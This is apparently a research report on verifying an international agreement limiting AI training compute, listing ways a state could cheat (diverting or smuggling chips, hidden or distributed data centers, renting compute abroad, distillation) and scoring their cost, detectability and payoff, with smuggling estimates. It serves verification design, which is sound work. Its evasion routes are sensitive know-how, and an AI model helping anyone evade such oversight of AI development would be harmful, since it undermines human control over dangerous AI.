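# How a state could cheat on an international AI agreement: listing the routes and estimating their cost, detectability and payoff

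## The kind of agreement a cheater would face

An international agreement on advanced AI would limit how large an AI system anyone may train and give outsiders the means to check that states comply. Researchers have drafted several such agreements, mostly out of concern that AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control. The drafts assume little trust between the signatories. In this report, a cheater is a state, or an organization it shelters, that breaks the rules while claiming to keep them. An evasion route is a distinct way for a cheater to gain a forbidden AI capability unnoticed. The verifier, which tries to detect cheating, could be a treaty body, its inspectors, or the intelligence services of a rival state. How hard a route is depends on what the agreement forbids.

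### Where diplomacy stands

No binding international limit on AI training is in force. The closest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue between the United States and China on a much narrower subject. China's commerce ministry announced in September 2026 that the two sides had held a first session on AI within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi Jinping's state visit that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue, open a communication channel for AI-related incidents and hold the next round in November.

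That round had not yet taken place on 24 November, according to Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), and was scheduled for the 27th, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Whether the two delegations met that day is unconfirmed.

There is little evidence that the US and China would have discussed a cap on training. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two countries could set up a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents, but were unlikely to agree on comprehensive AI governance.

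Presidents Trump and Xi reached one understanding on AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and the White House's domestic AI accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. A state therefore has no training limit to break today, so any estimate of its chances of cheating successfully has to start from a draft agreement.

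### Chips, FLOP and H100-equivalents

Training produces an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well on a large body of data. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training a leading model ties up thousands of processors for weeks or months. A single act of inference takes very little computing power, though a popular service needs a great many processors to serve all its users at once. The same hardware does both jobs, so a verifier who finds a building full of busy processors does not yet know whether they are training a model or running one.

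These processors are AI chips, built for training and running large models. Because chips differ in speed, analysts usually measure computing capacity in equivalents of one chip, Nvidia's H100. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents has the computing capacity of 1,000 H100s, whatever chips it contains.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, and the speed of a chip or cluster is the number of FLOP it can perform per second (FLOP/s). A slow cluster can complete a large training run if it runs for long enough, which matters to anyone trying to hide a cluster. A compute threshold is the amount of computing above which an agreement forbids or monitors a training run or a cluster.

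An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. Real training runs reach only part of that peak. At an assumed 40%, each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and 10,000 chips deliver 4 × 10^18. At that speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about a month. Sixteen chips, which together deliver 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, need about five years for a run of 10^24 FLOP. The table shows the same calculation for other sizes.

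| Cluster | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

(Arithmetic, at 40% of peak speed. In an 8-bit format the chip is about twice as fast, which would halve every entry.)

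Progress in AI comes from computing power, data and algorithms. Most proposals regulate computing power because it is the only one of the three that a verifier can hope to count. A person can carry data and algorithms across a border on a drive. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), chips and the data centers that house them are the only input with a notable physical footprint. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) also lists the bottlenecks in chip supply: the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the lithography machines for them, and only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require.

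A compute threshold is still a proxy for the dangerous capability that the drafters want to prevent, and nobody knows how many FLOP that capability takes. A cheater wants that capability, so any way of gaining it without using more compute is a possible evasion route.

### The reference agreement

The rest of this report uses as its reference agreement a draft by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence until the risks are under control, potentially for decades. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

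The draft prohibits new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the coalition monitors them. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are unrestricted. Koopmanschap and Barten also list a separate ban at 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training of an existing model.

These limits are low by present standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took roughly 5 × 10^24. Both runs would exceed the ban's threshold several times over, although people could still use existing models. The limits are deliberately cautious because a threshold that is too high could be catastrophic, and because a run of 10^24 FLOP will produce a better model in a few years than it does now.

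The draft also governs where chips may be kept. No one may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility; 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Coalition states would have to find existing chips, move them into monitored facilities and track every new chip from the factory. A declared site is a data center that its owner has reported to the verifier and opened to monitoring. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the hardware there until engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that can take over some of the inspectors' work. A hidden site is an unreported place with enough AI chips to break the agreement. To find one, the verifier would combine supply-chain records, data on electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspicious place. The United States and China would also watch each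 other by national technical means, which are satellites and intercepts that don't need the observed state's permission.

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only this one calls for consolidating chips at monitored facilities. Under that rule, keeping 500 H100s in an unreported warehouse is itself a violation, so an inspector who finds them does not need to prove what they were computing, which would be difficult.

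A cluster within the 16-chip allowance passes 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, by the arithmetic above, so its owner could complete a run that legally requires approval without an inspector present. The allowance is tolerable because the same cluster would need five years to reach the banned level of compute. That protection depends on the owner not linking many such clusters over a network, a case that a later amendment addresses by adding a limit on memory.

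It also assumes that algorithms do not improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If this continued for five years after signature, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP at the start would take about 4 × 10^21, and the 16 chips that needed five years would need about a week. Sudden jumps are also possible. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

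For this reason the draft restricts research as well as hardware. It would prohibit work that advances AI toward superintelligence or would undermine verification, with checks ranging from interviews to whistleblower programs. Its authors call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, and they have not settled which research to forbid. A cheater would therefore have room to dispute whether its research broke the rules, which the FLOP limits do not allow.

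Scher and colleagues believe that their draft would have been technically sufficient if states had implemented it at the time of writing, in November 2025, but no one has tested the system. They concede two weaknesses relevant to cheating. First, the draft depends on the current way of building AI, in which better models take large amounts of computing. Second, it lets AI chips continue to exist, so a state that decided to abandon the agreement could move quickly, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if the coalition scrapped the chips and the factories. They accept the shorter warning time so that today's AI can stay in use.

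Open breakout of this kind and refusing to sign are different problems from cheating. For both, the draft relies on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the offending project. A cheater faces the same penalties, but only once it is caught.

### Looser limits

Other drafters would set the threshold much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the figures. Four of the eight proposals they cover specify thresholds, and the other four deal with verification methods and leave the thresholds unspecified.

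| Proposal (all 2025) | Training ban above | License or monitoring from | Ban on clusters faster than | Clusters regulated from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

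The threshold of the loosest ban on total FLOP is 1,000 times that of the strictest. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre also propose limits on computing speed, of 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s respectively. At the H100's peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, these correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 chips. The largest cluster that Miotti and colleagues would allow would need about eight years to reach their ban on total FLOP, so a cheater in a hurry would break the speed limit first. The same run would take nine and a half months at Aguirre's ceiling, so both limits would matter there (own calculations).

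A stricter agreement can be easier to cheat on, because a violation requires fewer chips. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, a cheater needs to run 1,000 H100s undisturbed for a month, and the verifier has to search the many buildings that could hold them. Under a ban at 10^27 FLOP, the cheater needs roughly 100,000 chips for most of a year, which is far harder to conceal. But the looser ban also leaves much more capability legal, perhaps including the capability that the agreement was meant to prevent. The drafters disagree about how much danger lies between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and the evidence does not settle the question.

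### Who would cheat

Scher, the draft's lead author, names three kinds of violator in a 2026 follow-up paper. He was considering violations of the research restrictions, but the same parties could also break the limits on chips and training.

The most formidable cheater is a secret state project, a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. It is highly competent at security, it may own unreported data centers, and the verifier may not know the project exists. Cost is unlikely to stop it, but anything it does on a large scale, from buying chips to drawing power, may leave a trace.

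An established AI developer is in almost the opposite position. Scher's examples are OpenAI, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect, a smaller American company. The verifier knows such firms by name and can put auditors in their offices. They generally obey the law, but no one is better at building AI, and their permitted work can look much like forbidden work. The verifier has to determine what they are doing with equipment it already knows about.

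The remaining type is a small group of researchers, such as rogue academics or enthusiasts who reject the agreement on principle. With few chips, they would make slow progress, if any, unless they found a new way of building AI that needs far less computing. They fully count as cheaters only where a state shelters them, but a state might find it convenient to ignore them.

Criminal law would deter some potential cheaters more than others. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the total effort in frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Most of that fall would presumably come from companies, their investors and individual researchers, who would risk prosecution. A project acting on its own government's orders would not face that risk, but it would still have to find staff. Scher puts the number of people who matter for frontier AI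 development in the thousands or tens of thousands, and many of them work for developers that the verifier already knows.

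## How to list the routes and score them

A verifier is less likely to miss routes if it works backward from the forbidden result the cheater wants. It can list everything that result requires, then ask how a cheater could hide each item from the verifier. If it instead starts from the methods it already has, such as satellites and inspections, and asks how a cheater might defeat each one, it will omit any route that no existing method addresses.

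### From the forbidden result to its requirements

The most obvious result the reference agreement forbids is a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. That limit is only a proxy for dangerous capability, so the analysis should start from the capability and treat a large training run as one way to get it. An analyst who started from the training run would overlook distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it gains some of the stronger model's ability.

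The next step is to list what each way of getting the capability requires. A large training run takes AI chips, a site to house them, power, people, algorithms and data. Distillation can take far fewer chips, but the cheater needs a stronger model's outputs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that high-end AI chips are fairly specialized, which is a reason to track them besides their physical footprint. Electricity has a large footprint too, but it has so many other uses that tracking it would intrude much more on unrelated business.

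For each requirement, the analyst then lists the possible sources. A cheater could have chips made secretly, divert them between the factory and the data center, or hold back some that it owned before the agreement. It could also misuse chips at a declared site or rent them in another country. To get people, it could recruit them secretly or move staff over from permitted work.

Finally, the analyst joins the pieces into complete routes, because a cheater needs all the requirements at once. A state that has diverted chips must still house and power them, so a verifier who missed the diversion may notice the building. This step also shows which requirements a cheater can avoid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends relying mainly on tracking chips rather than on finding secret data centers, partly because of distributed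 training, in which chips at several separate places train one model over a network. A cheater who can train this way doesn't need a large building but still needs the chips.

### Two nuclear precedents

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities, uses a similar procedure called acquisition path analysis. Its analysts use what they know about a state's nuclear industry to list every technically plausible path to weapons-usable material. The state might divert declared material, misuse a declared plant, build a secret one, import material illicitly, or combine these. A state with no declared enrichment plant cannot misuse one, so the analysts drop that path, but they always keep the path through a secret plant. They then estimate how long each path would take.

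The results determine what inspectors look for. Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues describe a software tool, Pathfinder, that sets performance targets for detecting individual steps along a path. According to the IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach*, the agency had drawn up approaches of this kind for 133 states by the end of 2022. Their weak point is the estimates of how long a path takes, which are uncertain and open to bias. A bad estimate can send inspectors to the wrong places.

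If the list omits a route, cheating by that route can go undetected. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that the IAEA's older safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments strengthened the system afterward.

The other precedent comes from the debate over a ban on nuclear tests. A test explosion gives off radioactive particles, light, sound and seismic waves. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) points out that a state testing in secret must keep all of these signals low enough to escape detection and identification. The panel in effect scored detectability and payoff together by also asking what other countries could add to their arsenals through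 tests small enough to go unnoticed, and how much that would affect American security.

Ten years later, a second committee shortened the list. In the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), it judged that, apart from tests below the detection level, only two evasion measures "warrant serious discussion". The first, mine masking, hides a test among the blasts of a working mine. The second, cavity decoupling, weakens the seismic waves, but doesn't eliminate them, by setting off the explosion in an underground chamber large enough that the blast does not stress the rock beyond its elastic limit. One of the council's calculations is for a one-kiloton explosion in a salt cavity about 25 meters in radius, a kilometer down. Digging such a chamber is a large project that could itself be discovered.

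### Four published schemes

Nobody has yet done the same for AI in full, but four published schemes divide up the cheater's options.

Baker's list of hiding places is the most detailed, but it covers only chips. A factory could under-report its output, or a state could run undeclared chip-making machines at a known factory or build a secret factory. A state could also divert chips from a data center, a storage depot, a shipment, or a plant that is supposed to destroy them. It could then hide them in an undeclared data center or inside a declared one. Baker adds a category for tampering with chips whose location the verifier knows.

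Baker also argues that the list is complete because a chip at an undeclared location was either produced secretly or moved there from a declared one, and the list covers both cases. This holds only if the initial count included every chip the state already owned when the agreement began. Any chips it missed were neither made in secret nor taken from a declared site, so the verifier would have to find them at their undeclared location.

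Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, work in the opposite direction. They take ten verification methods and list ways to evade each, usually in a phrase, such as underground sites against satellites, shell companies against financial monitoring, and doctored logs against data center inspections. They also pair each method with others that could cover its gaps, which helps a verifier decide what to add next. But they say their process was not systematic, and a list organized by method leaves out any route that none of the methods was meant to catch.

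The scheme of Baker and colleagues adapts the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. The verifier has four subgoals:

- Declared work is what its owner says it is.
- That work complies with the rules.
- Declared clusters do no undeclared work.
- No undeclared clusters exist, including chips scattered over many locations.

If all four hold, no large-scale computation (thousands of high-end chips running for several months) can have broken the agreement. But two thousand H100s running for two months at 40% of peak speed would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the reference agreement's limit (own calculation). A cheater could therefore exceed the limit with a run too small for this scheme to guarantee detection.

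Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem by where the chips are. A monitored facility may use its chips for forbidden work, new chips may reach someone outside the control system, and existing chips may already be hidden. The researchers expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as violations require less computing. Their scheme leaves out consumer graphics processors. It also doesn't address how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is an important omission if the most likely serious cheater is a government.

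The table sets the schemes against seven routes. "Partly" means that a scheme mentions or implies a route without working it out.

| Route | Baker | Wasil and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Koopmanschap and Barten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting chips before the verifier counts them | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Running a hidden data center | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spreading training over many small sites | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
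| Misreporting work at declared sites | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Renting computing power abroad | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Gaining capability without a large run | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Combining several routes | Partly | No | Partly | No |

All four cover the hidden data center, but none properly covers the routes for which the cheater needs few chips of its own. Baker and colleagues list renting computing abroad among the wider challenges, to be handled by bringing in every state that hosts large amounts of computing. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the reference agreement restricts cloud access for outsiders. A state might also gain capability without a large training run. Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors look for unauthorized algorithms at AI companies, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat better algorithms as a reason to keep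 lowering the threshold. No scheme lists distillation. These gaps exist because the schemes are built around counting chips, which is sensible for verification but too narrow for listing the ways to cheat.

### Cost, time, detectability and payoff

Scoring the routes helps separate the serious ones from the far-fetched ones. Four scores are enough for a first comparison. Each score needs a low, a central and a high estimate, because hardly any route has enough data to justify a single figure.

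Cost is the money and scarce resources, such as specialists, that the cheater uses. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the thousand chips that can reach 10^24 FLOP in a month cost about $31 million. Smuggled chips might cost more, and the site, power and staff are extra, so an analyst might enter $40 million to $100 million. A government could afford either figure, so the number of trusted specialists a state project needs is probably a better measure of its difficulty.

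A route's time is the period from the decision to cheat until the model is finished. The training run in this example takes a month, but getting the chips and preparing a site could take a year or more. Preparation should have its own estimate because it may leave more traces than the run.

Detectability is the probability that the verifier finds convincing evidence within a stated time. The time has to be part of the score, because a 50% chance of detection over ten years is of little use against a project that takes two. Wasil and colleagues want warning before the cheater has gained any meaningful advantage, so the natural period to use is the time the route takes.

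Payoff is the capability a cheater gains beyond what it would have had by complying, before it is caught and stopped. It can be measured roughly in computing power. A training run of 10^25 FLOP is ten times the reference agreement's limit, and if algorithms improved threefold each year, a tenfold advantage would be worth about two years of algorithmic progress (own calculation). Nobody can reliably predict from such a figure what the model could do. A cheater caught late may still keep the payoff, since a finished model is a file that its owner can copy.

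A simple formula connects the scores. Let D be the probability of detection before the model is finished, V the value of the payoff, L the loss if the cheater is caught, and C the cost, with the last three in the same unit. Then:

Expected gain = (1 − D) × V − D × L − C

If the cost is small, cheating is worthwhile whenever the chance of detection, D, is below V / (V + L), where V is the value of the payoff and L is the loss from the penalty. A state that values the payoff and fears the penalty equally would be deterred by a 50% chance of detection. If it values the payoff ten times as much as it fears the penalty, deterring it takes a 91% chance. Real governments do not calculate like this, and the formula ignores any gain from a project that is caught halfway. But the formula does show why deterrence is hard when a state expects the forbidden AI to be decisive, so the verifier has to find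 such a state's project early enough to stop it.

Baker and colleagues reason that a rational cheater will pick the subgoal with the lowest chance of detection, so a verification system is roughly as good as its weakest part. If an agreement has a 95% chance of catching diverted chips but only a 20% chance of catching rented ones, a cheater that can get what it wants by renting has about a 20% chance of being caught. The exception is that a cheater could commit small violations under several subgoals and combine the results. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the threshold for each subgoal lower than the overall one, for instance at half.

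### Combining chances of detection

Most routes expose the cheater to more than one method. Suppose that satellites have a 30% chance per year of revealing a certain hidden site, human sources 40% and financial records 20%. These numbers are purely illustrative. If the methods are independent, the site escapes all three for a year with probability 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336, so the verifier has a 66% chance of finding it. The site survives two years with probability 0.336², or about 0.11, which raises the verifier's chance to 89%. For n methods with yearly chances p1 to pn, over t years:

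D = 1 − [(1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn)]^t

The inputs are guesses, so the result should be a range. If each chance could be anywhere from half to 1.5 times its estimate, the one-year figure runs from 39% to 85% and the two-year figure from 63% to 98%.

Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong. A cheater with a spy inside the verifier's organization might learn what all three methods are designed to detect. If there is a 25% chance that a shared weakness like this makes all three fail permanently, each method's chance of detection when the weakness is absent must be higher (40%, 53% and 27%) to keep its average first-year performance unchanged. The combined chance of detection still falls, and it can never exceed 75%, however long the verifier waits.

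| Chance of a weakness that blinds all three methods | Detected within one year | Within two years | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 89% | 100% |
| 25% | 60% | 72% | 75% |
| 50% | 48% | 50% | 50% |

(Own calculations. Each method alone has the same first-year chance in every row.)

A small weakness shared by several detection methods barely affects the first year but takes away much of the benefit of waiting. An analyst should ask what could defeat several methods at once before adding another method. Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and electricity records as independent channels, and a building that looks ordinary may draw an unusual amount of power. But both signals weaken as a site gets smaller, so the two methods will tend to fail together for small sites.

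Some detection methods work only in sequence. A challenge inspection, for example, starts only after something has raised suspicion. If other sources have a 40% chance of pointing to the right building, and inspectors then have an 80% chance of confirming the violation, the sequence has a 32% chance of success. Counting the inspection as a separate method with an 80% chance would greatly overstate the chance of detection. Nuclear history suggests that much can depend on the first step. Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason the investigation began. In the fourth, Iraq, the agency had special powers after the Gulf War.

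Where inspectors check a known stock of chips, probability theory gives firmer numbers. If M chips out of N are missing or altered, and inspectors pick chips at random, the number of checks needed for a detection probability p is approximately:

log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

If 10,000 chips are missing from a declared stock of one million, about 230 checks give a 90% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only 100 are missing, the same chance requires about 23,000 checks. These estimates use a formula that Baker adapted from earlier work. It assumes that every check is conclusive, and it doesn't cover chips that were never declared.

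Most other detection probabilities are expert judgments. Baker thinks several of his proposed verification layers could each have at least a 90% chance of detecting cheating. He bases this on an analogy with nuclear inspections that worked, but nobody has tested the layers against someone hiding AI chips. Trial inspections in which a friendly team hides equipment would give better estimates.

### From a suspicion to a finding

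Detectability is the chance, judged before a verifier starts looking, that it will find the cheating. Once the verifier has evidence, the likelihood ratio measures how far that evidence should change its mind. The ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the state is cheating, divided by the probability of seeing it if the state is honest. The verifier multiplies the prior odds that the state is cheating by this ratio to get the new odds.

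Suppose the verifier puts the chance that a state is running a hidden site at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. It then receives a report of an unexplained order for data center equipment. If it would expect such a report in 60% of cases where a state is cheating and 10% of cases where it is not, the likelihood ratio is 6. Multiplying the odds by 6 gives 6 to 19, a probability of 24%. A second, independent piece of evidence with a ratio of 5 would raise the probability to 61%. If two agencies are repeating the same informant's claim, their reports count as one piece of evidence.

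An inspection that finds nothing is also evidence. If it had a 70% chance of exposing a violation, the likelihood ratio is 0.3, and a suspicion of 24% falls to 9%. Suspicion should fall very little after an inspection that was unlikely to expose a violation.

The same arithmetic shows why broad searches produce so many false alarms. If one of 10,000 buildings is a hidden site, a method that flags 90% of hidden sites and 1% of other buildings will flag about a hundred other buildings and probably the hidden site. Each flagged building then has less than a 1% chance of being the hidden site. The method is still useful, because inspectors can visit a hundred buildings more easily than ten thousand.

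A state's answers to questions can have a high likelihood ratio. Baker describes how Syria told the IAEA that certain material was for shielded radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. An honest government could give a false explanation by mistake, but a government with something to hide is more likely to give one.

The threshold for convincing evidence is a political decision. If the parties required 90% confidence that a state was cheating, a verifier who initially put the probability at 5% would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 171. For findings that remain ambiguous, Baker and colleagues propose increasingly severe responses, from requests for clarification through focused investigations to a temporary shutdown of the suspect's computing clusters. They also consider partial penalties, to stop a state from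 committing several doubtful violations that add up to a serious one.

### Objections to making the list

Nobody can prove that a list of routes is complete, though an analyst can sometimes come close on a narrow question. Baker's argument about chips works if the initial count was sound, and the four subgoals of Baker and colleagues logically cover all large-scale computing. No comparable argument covers capability in general, because a new algorithm could open a route that no one has described. Methods of training AI change every year, unlike the physics of underground explosions. An analyst can reserve some probability for unknown routes and revise the list regularly. An analyst can also find omissions through the multi-round exercises that Wasil and colleagues suggest, in which one team devises an evasion, another looks for ways to catch it, and the first tries again.

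Publishing the list may also help a cheater, though this is more of a concern with small groups than with governments, which can pay their own specialists to compile one. The verifier's side is more scattered, with treaty negotiators, chip companies and inspectors in several countries all needing to know what they are guarding against. The test-ban panels discussed cavity decoupling openly, and Wasil and colleagues published evasion techniques in outline. There seems to be no evidence on whether such publication has ever helped a violator. A reasonable compromise is to publish the routes, their likely traces and the countermeasures, but withhold operational details and the exact limits of the verifier's instruments.

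The political objection is that a long list of worst cases can make any agreement look unverifiable, as happened in the test-ban debate. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reports that opponents saw many ways to evade the ban and feared that secret tests could put the United States at a serious disadvantage, while supporters replied that such tests would be too small to affect the strategic balance. The 2002 panel, which included three former directors of American weapons laboratories, challenged several of the opponents' concerns about monitoring, according to the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*.

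Scoring payoff as well as detectability keeps readers from overrating a route that is nearly impossible to detect but gains the cheater almost nothing. Readers may also overestimate the danger from a long list if they forget that each route has several steps. If a cheater has an 80% chance of getting through each of four steps unnoticed, and the steps are independent, it has only a 41% chance of completing the route unnoticed.

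But this defense is weaker for AI than it was for nuclear tests. The test-ban panel could draw on decades of weapons design to judge what a foreign laboratory would learn from a small explosion. No one has comparable knowledge of what a model trained just above 10^24 FLOP could do, particularly after several years of better algorithms. The payoff scores for AI routes will therefore have wide ranges, and an analyst who dismisses a route because its central estimate is low may be ignoring the outcome the agreement was meant to prevent.

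## Diverting chips before they are counted

A cheating state that needs its own chips can try to divert them between the factory and a declared site, before the verifier counts them. Smugglers already do something similar. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2025, but smugglers have kept getting them into the country. The size of this trade is the best available evidence of how many chips can be diverted while a government is trying to prevent it.

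### From known cases to a total

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's computing power. These figures exclude chips located abroad that Chinese customers rent.

Epoch made two estimates, one from each end of the trade. The first starts with alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and investigative journalism. These total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up nearly 90% of the total. In one, American prosecutors allege that people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer diverted servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch converts to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore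 that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and Epoch converts the missing 50,000 to 111,000 H100-equivalents.

Neither case is proven. Prosecutors charged three people in the Super Micro case in March 2026 but did not name the company as a defendant, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation, but the official statement described in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* announces no charges. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. Epoch's model therefore assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It then subtracts about another fifth to allow for inaccurate reports.

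The model then divides by the share of smuggling that has been discovered. Epoch's central guess is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, although a note to the study gives the upper end as 60%. The total depends heavily on this share. In a rough version of the calculation, putting the two big cases at the midpoints of their ranges reduces the list to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and the discount for inaccurate reports reduces it to about 150,000. The total is then about 610,000 if the share is 25%, 1.5 million if it is 10%, and 190,000 if it is 80% (own calculation). Epoch's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this side.

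Nobody has measured the detection rate, which affects Epoch's estimate more than any other number. Epoch guessed it by analogy, using evidence that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. Epoch plausibly argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades, since catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments.

The second estimate starts from the market inside China, where reporters in 2024 found between 70 and 100 sellers. The model multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each one handles, which could be from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then scales the result up, because buyers probably import some chips without going through a seller. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an upper end of 2.3 million.

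The two results should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a user. Epoch averages the simulated values from both, which narrows the range. That narrowing would be fully justified only if the errors in the two results were independent. Some of the same chips probably appear in both, so the real uncertainty is likely wider than the published range.

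### Other estimates and earlier forecasts

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already estimated how many chips were smuggled in 2024. Its report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of about 140,000 and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a third estimate, extending the CNAS figure through 2025 to a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

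All three medians lie within one another's ranges, but the estimates are not independent, which weakens this confirmation. ChinaTalk took its 2024 number from CNAS, and Epoch's resale model uses CNAS's assumptions about sellers and volumes. The estimates are also sensitive to news. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents when the Super Micro allegations became public.

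*AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) forecast the trade for 2025 before any of this evidence existed. It covered two pathways, in which smugglers either set up many shell companies that each placed small orders with distributors, or ran a few real cloud companies as fronts and bought in bulk. The forecasts assumed that smugglers would aim for large quantities and that governments would add no new countermeasures.

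| Estimate (physical chips) | Year | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird, shell companies | 2025 | 1,500 | 10–190,000 |
| Grunewald and Aird, cloud fronts | 2025 | 14,000 | 900–210,000 |
| Grunewald and Aird, overall | 2025 | 5,500 | 150–200,000 |
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 |
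| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |

(The forecasts have 95% ranges and the later estimates 90% ranges. The CNAS and ChinaTalk figures are as Epoch reproduces them.)

If Epoch is right, the overall forecast was about fifty times too low, and the true number was above the top of its range. Epoch's figure is also an estimate, but the indictment alone suggests that the forecast was too low. Prosecutors claim that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. At the average price in the Super Micro case, that is about 16,000 chips, or three times the forecast for the whole year (own calculation).

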